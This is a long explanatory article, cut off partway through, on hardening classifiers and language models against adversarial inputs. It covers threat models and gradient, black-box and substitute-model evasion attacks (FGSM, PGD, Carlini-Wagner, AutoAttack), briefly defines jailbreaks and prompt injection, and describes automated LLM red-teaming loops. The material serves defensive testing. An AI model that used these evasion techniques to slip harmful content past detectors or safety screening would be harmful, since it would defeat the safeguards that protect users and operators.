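# Hardening AI models against adversarial inputs: finding the inputs that cause false positives and false negatives, and building models that withstand them

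## What model hardening is and which errors it is meant to prevent

Model hardening means designing and training an AI model to keep answering correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Most of the models involved are classifiers, which sort email into spam and legitimate mail, files into malware and ordinary software, or photographs by the kind of object they show. Chatbots with safety training also count, because they have to separate the requests they should answer from those they should refuse. Ordinary testing measures how often a model errs on the inputs that happen to arrive. Hardening is meant for cases where an attacker, such as a spammer or a malware author, is searching for errors and will reuse each one after finding it.

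Researchers call an input built to make a model err an adversarial example. The MITRE ATLAS entry "Predictive AI Model Hardening", revised on 31 July 2026, describes hardening as designing and training models that "maintain intended performance when presented with adversarial examples". ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and of countermeasures, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Predictive models output a label or a number, whereas generative models write text or make pictures. The entry covers physical changes, such as stickers on a road sign, as well as digital ones, such as altered pixels. It lists four kinds of technique: adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels; robust architectures, which are network designs that are harder to fool; defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs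 of another; and certified methods, which prove that no change below a stated size can alter the answer.

A technique's listing in ATLAS is not evidence that it works. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) judge that three classes of defence have held up: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (a certified method that takes the model's most likely answer under random noise) and formal verification, which checks a network's behaviour with mathematical proof tools. The taxonomy does not list robust architectures as a separate class, and it reports that an attack by Carlini and Wagner overcame defensive distillation.

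Even the approved defences have drawbacks. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs, and formal verification scales poorly to large networks. Vassilev and colleagues say that building a model that resists evasion and stays accurate is an open problem. They also point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers rely on, so the evidence for most defences so far comes from experience.

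Hardening in the strict sense changes the model itself. ATLAS lists related measures separately, including detectors for adversarial inputs, preprocessing that cleans inputs before they reach the model, and model ensembles. Hardening also differs from protection against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

### From a score to a decision

The simplest kind of classifier computes a number, called the score, from each input and flags the input if its score is above a threshold.

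Spam filters show the mechanism without any deep learning. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two of them in 2005 on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, with nearly 290,000 features, mostly words. One was a naive Bayes filter, which gives every word a weight and adds the weights up:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legit)]

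The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each further term compares how often a word occurs in spam with how often it occurs in legitimate mail. A word ten times as common in spam adds about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) to the score, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail subtracts the same amount. A spammer who cannot remove the words that raise the score can exploit this by adding words that lower it. A deep network replaces the sum with millions of nonlinear operations, but it also outputs scores. When there are many classes, it usually picks the one with the highest score.

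A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless input that the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful input that the model lets through, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it lets through. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones, so either rate can be made as low as desired by letting the other rise. Lowd and Meek therefore fixed the false-positive rate at 10% when comparing how much spam different filters missed. They acknowledged that 10% seems high and attributed part of it to users who had mislabelled their mail. When they tried 5% instead, the filters were more vulnerable to attack, presumably because the threshold was higher and a typical spam message's score had to drop less to fall below it.

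Where the threshold belongs depends on what each error costs. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, worked this out for a filter that wants to maximise its expected benefit. It should flag a message when

P(spam | message) / P(legit | message) > (loss from a false alarm) / (loss from a miss)

If blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as letting spam through, the filter should block a message only when the odds that it is spam exceed ten to one.

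Both errors have counterparts in language models. A miss is a harmful request that the model answers, and a false alarm is a harmless request that it refuses, which developers call over-refusal. Many developers add a guard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers using a score and a threshold. The language model's own tendency to refuse has no threshold to adjust, so developers change it through training. One attack on language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that a user writes to get around the model's restrictions. Another is prompt injection, in which text placed in material that the model reads for someone, such as a web page, is wrongly followed as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues describe a jailbreak in which a chatbot refused a request in plain English but complied when the forbidden term was presented in a different visual form, although both prompts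 had the same meaning. MITRE ATLAS lists defences for generative models in separate entries, chiefly "guardrails" for screening around the model and "alignment" for training the model itself.

### What the errors cost when harm is rare

Even low error rates can make most of a classifier's flags wrong when harmful inputs are rare, as they usually are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier misses 5% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The classifier catches 95 harmful inputs but raises about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

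Accuracy does not show that most of the classifier's flags are wrong. The classifier is right on 99.5% of all inputs, but a program that never flags anything would be right on 99.99%. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500, roughly a fiftieth of its current value.

Suppose attackers learn to disguise their inputs and the miss rate rises to 60%. The operator can lower the threshold until the miss rate falls to 20%, but this raises the false-positive rate to 3%.

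| Situation | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Attack, same threshold | 40 | 60 | 5,000 | 0.8% |
| Attack, lower threshold | 80 | 20 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Attack, hardened model (hypothetical) | 80 | 20 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

The lower threshold catches 40 more harmful inputs but adds 25,000 false alarms, or 625 for each extra catch. At one minute per flag, daily review time grows from about 84 hours to about 500. Moving the threshold only trades one type of error for the other. The last row shows the purpose of hardening, which is to catch the same 80 harmful inputs under attack without adding false alarms.

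An attacker may also want to cause false alarms. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which adding common words to the mail a spam filter learned from reduced its precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam. It fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other, and the filter became more likely to flag legitimate mail. That attack worked through the training data, but an attacker could have the same motive for manipulating any input, because people switch off a filter that blocks enough legitimate mail.

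The early theory left out attackers who want to discredit a filter or overload its reviewers. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues set up, the adversary can alter only malicious messages, and innocent ones always arrive unchanged. This describes a spammer who wants to sell something reasonably well. Preventing both false positives and false negatives is hardest in computer security. Vassilev and colleagues observe that anomaly detectors there need very low rates of both errors at once, and that trying to meet all such demands together leaves models open to attack.

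### Describing the attacker

Continuous research on such attacks began with spam in 2004, although NIST's account starts with a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li. In the 2004 work, Dalvi and colleagues described an adversary "seeking to make the classifier produce false negatives" and treated filtering as a game between the adversary and the classifier. Lowd and Meek followed with their word attacks in 2005. That same year, spammers began to put their text inside pictures. Filter makers responded with software that read the text, and the spammers then covered the pictures in noise. In 2013, two groups independently found a general method, which was to compute how the model's score responds to each part of the input and change the input accordingly. Biggio and colleagues were trying to evade malware detectors. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned,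 and looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. They expected visible changes to the object or the background, but found changes that people could hardly notice. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli object to dating the whole field from the Szegedy paper. Biggio has a stake in the question because he co-wrote the other 2013 paper, but the earlier work on spam supports the objection.

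Because attacks vary so much, a defence needs a threat model, which states what attackers it claims to withstand by specifying what they want, what they know and what they may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, arguing that without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier should then change its label.

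The first consideration is the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong answer or a particular one. For malware detection, Carlini and colleagues suggest that the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and that the reverse error, flagging benign programs as malicious, "may be uninteresting". The day's traffic in the table above gives reason to doubt that, at least for anyone who has to pay reviewers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing attacks' success rates when their threat models or objectives differ. A hidden trigger planted during training that forces a chosen action and a printed patch that only degrades performance pose different risks, even if both succeed 80% of the time.

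#### How large a change

For images, the usual limit on the attacker is a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The attacker starts from a real input x and may submit any altered version x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. The two most common distances are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

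The choice of distance measure determines which changes count as small. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting every pixel by 0.03 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.03 and an ℓ2 distance of 3 (0.03 times the square root of 10,000, the number of pixels). Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 therefore allows only the first change, and an ℓ2 limit of 1 allows only the second. A robustness figure means little unless it is reported with both the distance measure and ε.

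Such budgets assume that a small change does not alter an input's true class, so a correct classifier should give the same answer before and after it. This assumption holds reasonably well for photographs but poorly for other material. A malware author can rewrite any amount of a program as long as it still does its damage, and a spammer can change a message freely as long as it stays readable and sells the product. Real attackers of image classifiers often ignore the budgets too. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of running any optimisation.

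Carlini and colleagues grant that the distance-based threat model is highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails on small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions. The argument is sound, but passing the test does not show that a model would withstand other changes, such as cropping the image.

#### What the attacker knows

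In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. Grey-box attacks lie between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. Lowd and Meek found that a spammer with no feedback from the filter needed to add up to 150 well-chosen words to get half of the blocked spam through, while one who could send test messages and see whether they were blocked needed 30.

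Black-box attacks are closer to what most attackers can do, but researchers prefer to test with white-box attacks because a model that withstands the best-informed attacker will also withstand the others, while the converse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues add Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography. The defender should assume that the method is public and keep secret only what is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) applies the same terms to language models and extends them to the attacker's computing effort. A defence that takes an hour to break on a laptop differs in practice from one that takes a month on a cluster, even if the attacker's knowledge is the same.

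#### What the test measures

Once the threat model is fixed, researchers usually report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model answers correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still answers correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would cover every permitted alteration of each input, but testers cannot try them all, so they use the strongest attack they have. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower it.

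Random trials can't replace attacks in testing, because they are likely to miss rare failures that an adversary would deliberately look for. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack can rank models in opposite orders. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against how much the attacker can change the input, since the model that is most accurate without an attack may lose accuracy fastest as the changes grow. In their example, a humanoid robot's vision system had to tell 28 household objects apart. One version rejected any image that lay too far from its training examples. This helped against small perturbations but failed against larger ones, and it caused some extra errors when there was no attack. Lowd and Meek's comparison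 of two spam filters gave more mixed results. Their maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-positive rate, but it gave a few words such large weights that a single one could move a typical spam message more than halfway to being classified as legitimate. This suggested that the filter would be more fragile. But when spammers couldn't test messages against the filters, naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat, because they could guess which words would get past it from public collections of text.

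The last term is the adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Carlini and colleagues consider this the most important part of any evaluation. They say tests with non-adaptive attacks have "very limited utility", because existing attacks were designed around earlier defences. Biggio and Roli give an example. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear version of the detector, and they credited the nonlinearity, which they thought was too hard for an attacker to invert. But the attack was suitable only for linear classifiers, so the low figure was due more to the attack than to the detector. Biggio's group then computed the gradient of a nonlinear classifier's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest,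 and used it to lower the scores of malicious files until they passed as legitimate. Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too.

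## Finding inputs that the model wrongly lets through

To find misses, a tester starts with harmful inputs that the model catches and looks for altered versions that it lets through. The tester has to decide beforehand which alterations to allow.

### Which changes count

For photographs, a perturbation budget ε usually limits the changes, which makes searching easy. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so a search can change each one slightly and always produce a valid picture. This doesn't work for text or programs, because there is nothing halfway between two words, and changing an arbitrary byte of a program may stop it from running.

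NIST's taxonomy describes two research groups that attacked security classifiers, including detectors of malicious network traffic. Both found that attacks designed for continuous data produced inputs that could not exist. An example would be a traffic record whose average packet is larger than its largest. Both groups then made their attacks follow the rules of the data. One built the known relations between features into a gradient search. The other used an algorithm to learn the rules, then moved each adversarial example to a point that obeyed them.

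Many security classifiers process only features, such as counts and flags, that a program computes from a file. A search over features can find a valid combination that passes as harmless but is useless to an attacker, because nobody can write working malware that has it. NIST credits Pierazzi and colleagues with defining a search over changes to the software itself. They used it to build working Android malware that evaded detection.

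A phishing page has to convince a person as well as get past the detector. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analyses a 2021 contest in which contestants could rewrite the HTML of ten phishing pages only if each page still looked the same in a browser. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) automates the search for such changes. Real phishers also make changes that visitors can see, in which case the tester needs to know whether people still fall for the page. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues) studies how users perceive these altered pages.

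A pattern on a physical object that fools a classifier in one photograph may fail from another angle or in different light, so attackers optimise it over many simulated views at once. Researchers have used printed spectacle frames to avoid identification by face recognition systems or to pass as someone else.

### Following the gradient

A tester who has the model's weights can compute which changes to an input would do the most damage. The computation needs a loss, a number that rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for every pixel, how fast the loss would rise if the pixel became brighter. An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the same loss that training lowered by adjusting the weights.

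Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the original input x, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. The attack brightens a pixel by ε if that raises the loss and darkens it by ε if darkening does. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel's change separately, so the attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel by less than ε.

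Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A simple classifier without hidden layers got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits after a change of this size because the originals are almost pure black and white.

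#### The linear case

For a linear classifier the method is exact, and the arithmetic shows why many tiny changes are enough. The score is a weighted sum of the inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and so 3,072 inputs. Suppose that the weights average 0.01 in absolute size and that ε is 8/255, about 0.031. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight by ε and increases every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of the weight, and together they lower it by

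ε · ‖w‖₁ = 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 30.72. The shift is a little smaller if some pixels are already fully black or white.

A harmful image that scored 0.5 above the threshold would end up well below it. The attacker doesn't need the whole budget, since a change of 0.5 / 30.72, or about 4/255, per input brings the score down to the threshold. Reversing the sign of every change raises the score by the same 0.96, which turns a harmless image that scored 0.5 below the threshold into a false alarm. The same search finds either kind of error, depending on the starting image and the direction (the next section covers searches for false alarms). *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for both directions. With the threshold at zero, moving each input by 2|score| / ‖w‖₁ in the right direction turns the score into its negative.

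Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight had size 0.01 and each input moved up or down by ε at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.017, which is 55 times less.

Goodfellow and colleagues also confirmed the linear case on real data. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and rose to 99% under the attack with ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from mostly linear parts to make them easier to train.

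*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against that theory. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear inside each one. If the linear theory were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. In the experiments, they lay in different regions, and the networks were less linear along the attack's direction than along random ones. The attack works whichever explanation is right, but the gradient at the original image can point the wrong way a short distance away, which is a good reason to take several small steps and recompute the gradient each time.

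#### Many steps, with limits

Projected gradient descent is the many-step version. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives its update as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L) )

where α is the size of one step and the gradient is the one at the current point xₜ. The projection Π returns the input to the nearest point within the budget. With an ℓ∞ budget it simply pulls back any pixel that has gone too far. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth takes it to 0.54, and the projection puts it back at 0.53. Other pixels may turn round partway when the sign of their gradient changes, which the single-step method can't allow for.

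A search like this can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though an input with a higher loss exists elsewhere within the budget. The usual remedy is to restart the search from random points near the original input and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) explains restarts as a way to escape such points. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) says they help especially against models trained for robustness.

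The step size also affects how strong an attack is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so an attack run for a thousand iterations may still be weak. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. When they compared it with six ordinary versions of PGD on 43 models, using cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models.

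Any limit on the changes to an input has to apply during the search for an attack. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) studied attacks that limit the sum of all pixel changes but not how those changes are spread. Such attacks tend to change a few pixels a lot. When the search also capped the change to each colour value at 32/255 or less, attacks on models without robust training kept a median of 97% of their success, because the search could make changes elsewhere in the image instead. Trimming a finished perturbation to fit the same cap worked far worse, in some cases by 88 percentage points. A tester who runs an unrestricted attack and then trims the result could easily mistake a vulnerable model for a robust one. The same is probably true for program files and web pages, where repairing an invalid input after the search may undo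 the changes that made it work.

#### The Carlini–Wagner margin

Cross-entropy can also leave an attack without a gradient to follow. When a model is extremely confident, the computer rounds the probability of the correct label to 1 and the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found this in an image classifier from Atzmon and colleagues that was right on 81.3% of unaltered images. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, while a set of four attacks, including that one, reduced it to 40.2%. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant changes none of its answers, but it made the result of an ordinary gradient attack much more accurate. This is an example of gradient masking, which is discussed in the section on testing.

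Carlini and Wagner avoided the problem by working with the raw scores, before the network converts them to probabilities. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they compared many possible attacks and chose the one that most consistently found better adversarial examples. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), writes its objective as

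minimise ‖x − x′‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max( largest other score − score of the target label, 0 )

The first term is the squared distance from the original. The second depends on f, the margin by which the attacker's target label trails the leading label. For a malware detector, the target label is "benign". If the altered file scores 4 for malware and 1 for benign, f is 3, and the search tries to reduce it. As long as "benign" leads, f is zero, and the search only has to make the change smaller. The constant c sets the weight of success relative to distance, and attackers usually try several values.

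A successful run of projected gradient descent shows that an error exists within a given ε, while the Carlini–Wagner attack estimates the smallest change that can cause one. Both may fail to find the best solution, so the true smallest change could be smaller than either attack finds.

### Searching without the weights

Most attackers don't have the weights and have to learn from the model's answers, if they get any.

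When the model returns a score, an attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly raising one value in the input, submitting the result and noting how the score changes, then repeating this for every other value. Estimating one gradient this way for an input with 3,072 values takes 3,073 queries, including one for the original. Practical methods use fewer, well-chosen queries or don't estimate gradients at all. The Square Attack, for example, changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the score in the direction the attacker wants.

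When the model returns only a decision, an attacker usually learns nothing from small changes to a blocked input, because it stays blocked. The Boundary Attack instead starts with an input that the model already lets through and moves it in small random steps towards the harmful original, discarding every step that gets it blocked. HopSkipJump, a later method, needs fewer queries because it uses the model's decisions near the boundary to estimate the gradient there. According to NIST, recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries.

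An attacker can also avoid most or all queries to the target by training a substitute model for the same task, running a gradient attack on it, and submitting the results to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. NIST describes researchers who used such a substitute to evade the email protection of the security company Proofpoint. Carlini and Wagner recommend that defenders test for this by building adversarial examples that an unprotected model misclassifies with high confidence and checking that the hardened model resists them.

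The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort behind an attack because, as Apruzzese and colleagues conclude, it doesn't reflect time or expertise. In the phishing contest, seven detectors returned a phishing probability for any page a contestant submitted, and a page evaded a detector if the probability was below 0.1. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, relied on expert knowledge of HTML and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, though that overstates their work because they waited to see how many queries their rivals would use. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated its attack and spent little effort on it.

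Services in daily use also give attackers much less information than the contest did. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe Facebook's defences against spam as four layers. The first detects automated behaviour and stops rapid repeated queries. The next two check how an account got its access and how it behaves, and only the last examines the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Laboratory black-box tests therefore give the attacker unusually good feedback. Their results are useful for comparing models, but they are a weaker guide to how quickly someone could beat the whole service.

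### AutoAttack

Since every attack fails on some models, Croce and Hein combined four into a fixed set called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. The first raises the cross-entropy. The second uses a margin like Carlini and Wagner's, but divides it by a gap between the model's scores so that rescaling the scores has no effect, and it targets each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error, also with nine target labels. Each run of these three gradient attacks takes 100 steps. The Square Attack uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image.

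An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail on it. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, for two defences from 2020, one by Xiao and colleagues and one by Pang and colleagues. ε was about 8/255 for both.

| Test | Xiao and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 79.3% | 93.5% |
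| Robust accuracy in the original paper | 52.4% | 31.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 40.0% | 89.5% |
| Auto-PGD, rescaled margin | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| FAB | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Square Attack | 20.4% | 35.8% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 18.5% | 0.0% |

FAB had no success against the first model, while the gradient-free attack did best. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely worked against the second model, but the two other gradient attacks broke it completely. A tester who used only one attack could have badly misjudged either model.

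AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 published models tested. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of them. For the remaining model, the two results differed by only 0.03 points, and the original paper had used a test with 180 restarts that took far more computation.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public ranking that the section on testing discusses, uses it that way. AutoAttack suits image benchmarks better than security filters. The rescaled margin needs the third- and fourth-highest scores, so it doesn't work unchanged on a classifier with only two labels, such as "spam" and "legitimate". All four attacks also rely on perturbation budgets, which suit photographs better than email.

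### Automated search over text and files

A gradient can still guide the search when inputs are made of separate symbols. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses greedy coordinate gradient, a method other researchers developed to attack language models. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to choose promising positions and replacement values, tries a number of them, and keeps the best. Trying more candidates per step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already identified the positions that mattered. An attacker without gradients could run much the same search by picking replacements at random, but would need more trials.

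Language models can also search for these inputs. Usually, an attacking model writes a version of a request, the target model answers, and a third model judges whether the answer is harmful. The attacking model then uses that judgement to revise its next attempt. This method doesn't require access to the target's weights, and it produces readable text, which random substitutions rarely do. The results depend heavily on the judge. If its threshold for harm is too high, it will overlook real misses, and if the threshold is too low, it will count refusals and harmless answers as successful attacks, so people have to check a sample.

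Testing a model on old jailbreaks does not replace searching for new ones. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found that jailbreaks are often tailored to the model they were developed on and fail on others. A model that refuses every prompt on a list developed for other models may still answer harmful requests worded in ways that nobody has tried on it.

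### What real attackers do

Criminals seem to use much simpler methods. In the phishing study mentioned in the previous section, attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images. For that study, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial detector's records for July 2022, restricted to the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, so a person had to review them. Two of the researchers went through these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial, which took 4,600 pages.

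Masking was rare, appearing on 3 of the 100 pages. The most common trick, used on 25 pages, was to change the style of the company's name. Phishers also blurred the logo on 23 pages, cropped it on 20 and left it out of 13, and they left the company's name out of 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Most of these changes interfere with software that reads text in images, and phishers have used such tricks for decades.

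The study can't rule out that some attackers use gradients, because it covered only pages that the detector was unsure about. A good gradient attack would produce a page that the detector confidently scored as harmless, so the reviewers would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how the attackers made any given page, but they argue that attackers have little reason to use complicated tricks when simple ones work well enough.

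Other records suggest the same. A search of the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022, returned 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". According to NIST, the identity-checking company ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

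One reading of this evidence is that gradient attacks are the wrong test. Apruzzese and colleagues found that, of 88 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% ran their experiments on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his firm should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks that are more common already get past detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are a poor test of network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for break-ins. Outsiders can't see a detector's gradients or freely query it, and the features of network traffic constrain each other so tightly that few changes are possible. Attackers are more likely to make simple changes without knowing how the detector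 will respond. This conclusion supports the paper's own proposal to do without resource-intensive defences, but the obstacles the paper lists are real.

The usual argument for white-box testing is the opposite, that a worst-case search limits what simpler attackers can achieve, as long as they can make only the same changes. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves accept that nobody can rule out stronger attackers in future.

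That argument is valid only if the search is thorough and covers the changes that real attackers make, and tests that allow only small pixel changes leave out most of the phishers' tricks. The critics' evidence counts much more against limiting tests to small pixel changes than against using gradients or full knowledge of the model. A better test for a phishing detector would give the tester full access to the model and search over crops, blurs, missing names and rewritten HTML. It would be harder to run than AutoAttack and its results harder to compare between models, which helps explain why most researchers don't do it.

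### Sorting the misses

A long search can produce thousands of apparent misses, and they need sorting before anyone retrains a model on them.

An altered input must still be harmful to count as a false negative. A program can check a malware file by running it in a sealed test environment, but people have to judge whether a phishing page or a rewritten sentence is still harmful. In the phishing study, two researchers examined the pages independently and met regularly to settle disagreements.

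Sometimes the model labels its input correctly and the error comes from an earlier step. Apruzzese and colleagues describe another group's attack on a system that resizes images before classifying them. Resizing changed what the picture showed, and the classifier correctly labelled the resized version. Adding that version to the training data with the original picture's label would teach the classifier a mistake, so the resizing step needs fixing instead.

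Restarts and multiple attacks produce many duplicates, which are versions of the same original. AutoAttack counts each image once, however many of its attacks succeed. Misses on different originals can also be duplicates. Researchers have found single patterns, called universal perturbations, that cause errors when added to most images, and a thousand misses from one such pattern amount to one weakness. The tester should also keep variants of one miss together when dividing the data. If some go into training and others into the test, the hardened model will look better than it is.

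The remaining inputs can be grouped by cause, as in the study's counts of blurred logos and missing names. Blurred, cropped and stretched logos suggest a weakness in the part of the detector that reads text, while pages without a logo suggest that the detector depends too much on finding one. Grouping also separates attacks from ordinary gaps in the training data. About 4,500 of the 4,600 uncertain pages were non-adversarial but unlike anything in the training set, for instance because a company had introduced a new logo. For these pages, the detector needed newer examples more than hardening.

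Which group of misses to fix first shouldn't depend on size alone, because an automated search mostly finds the kinds it was designed to look for. A small group that anyone can reproduce with an image editor is usually more urgent than a large one that requires the model's weights.

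## Finding harmless inputs that the model wrongly flags

To find false alarms, a tester starts with harmless inputs that the model passes and looks for versions that it flags. If the changes are too small to affect what a picture shows, the tester can reverse the direction of the gradient search from the previous section. With larger changes, and with most changes to text and files, a search that raises the model's score can also make the input harmful, and then the model is right to flag it. For example, a newsletter becomes spam if the tester keeps adding typical spam phrases to it.

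The two searches therefore come with different conditions:

miss: the lowest score among inputs that are still harmful

false alarm: the highest score among inputs that are still harmless

A computer can work out the model's score for an input in milliseconds, but checking that the input is harmless takes a person or a reliable rule. Rules exist for some inputs. For example, a login page on a bank's own domain is almost certainly genuine, however odd it looks. For requests to a chatbot, people usually have to decide using a written policy, and they will disagree about some requests.

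### Traffic, contrast pairs and search

False alarms are easiest to find in real traffic, among the inputs the model flagged. In the example from the first section, a reviewer who read 100 flags would find about 98 false alarms, while the five misses were scattered among nearly 995,000 unflagged inputs. The tester should also sample inputs that scored just below the threshold, because lowering the threshold would turn the harmless ones into false alarms.

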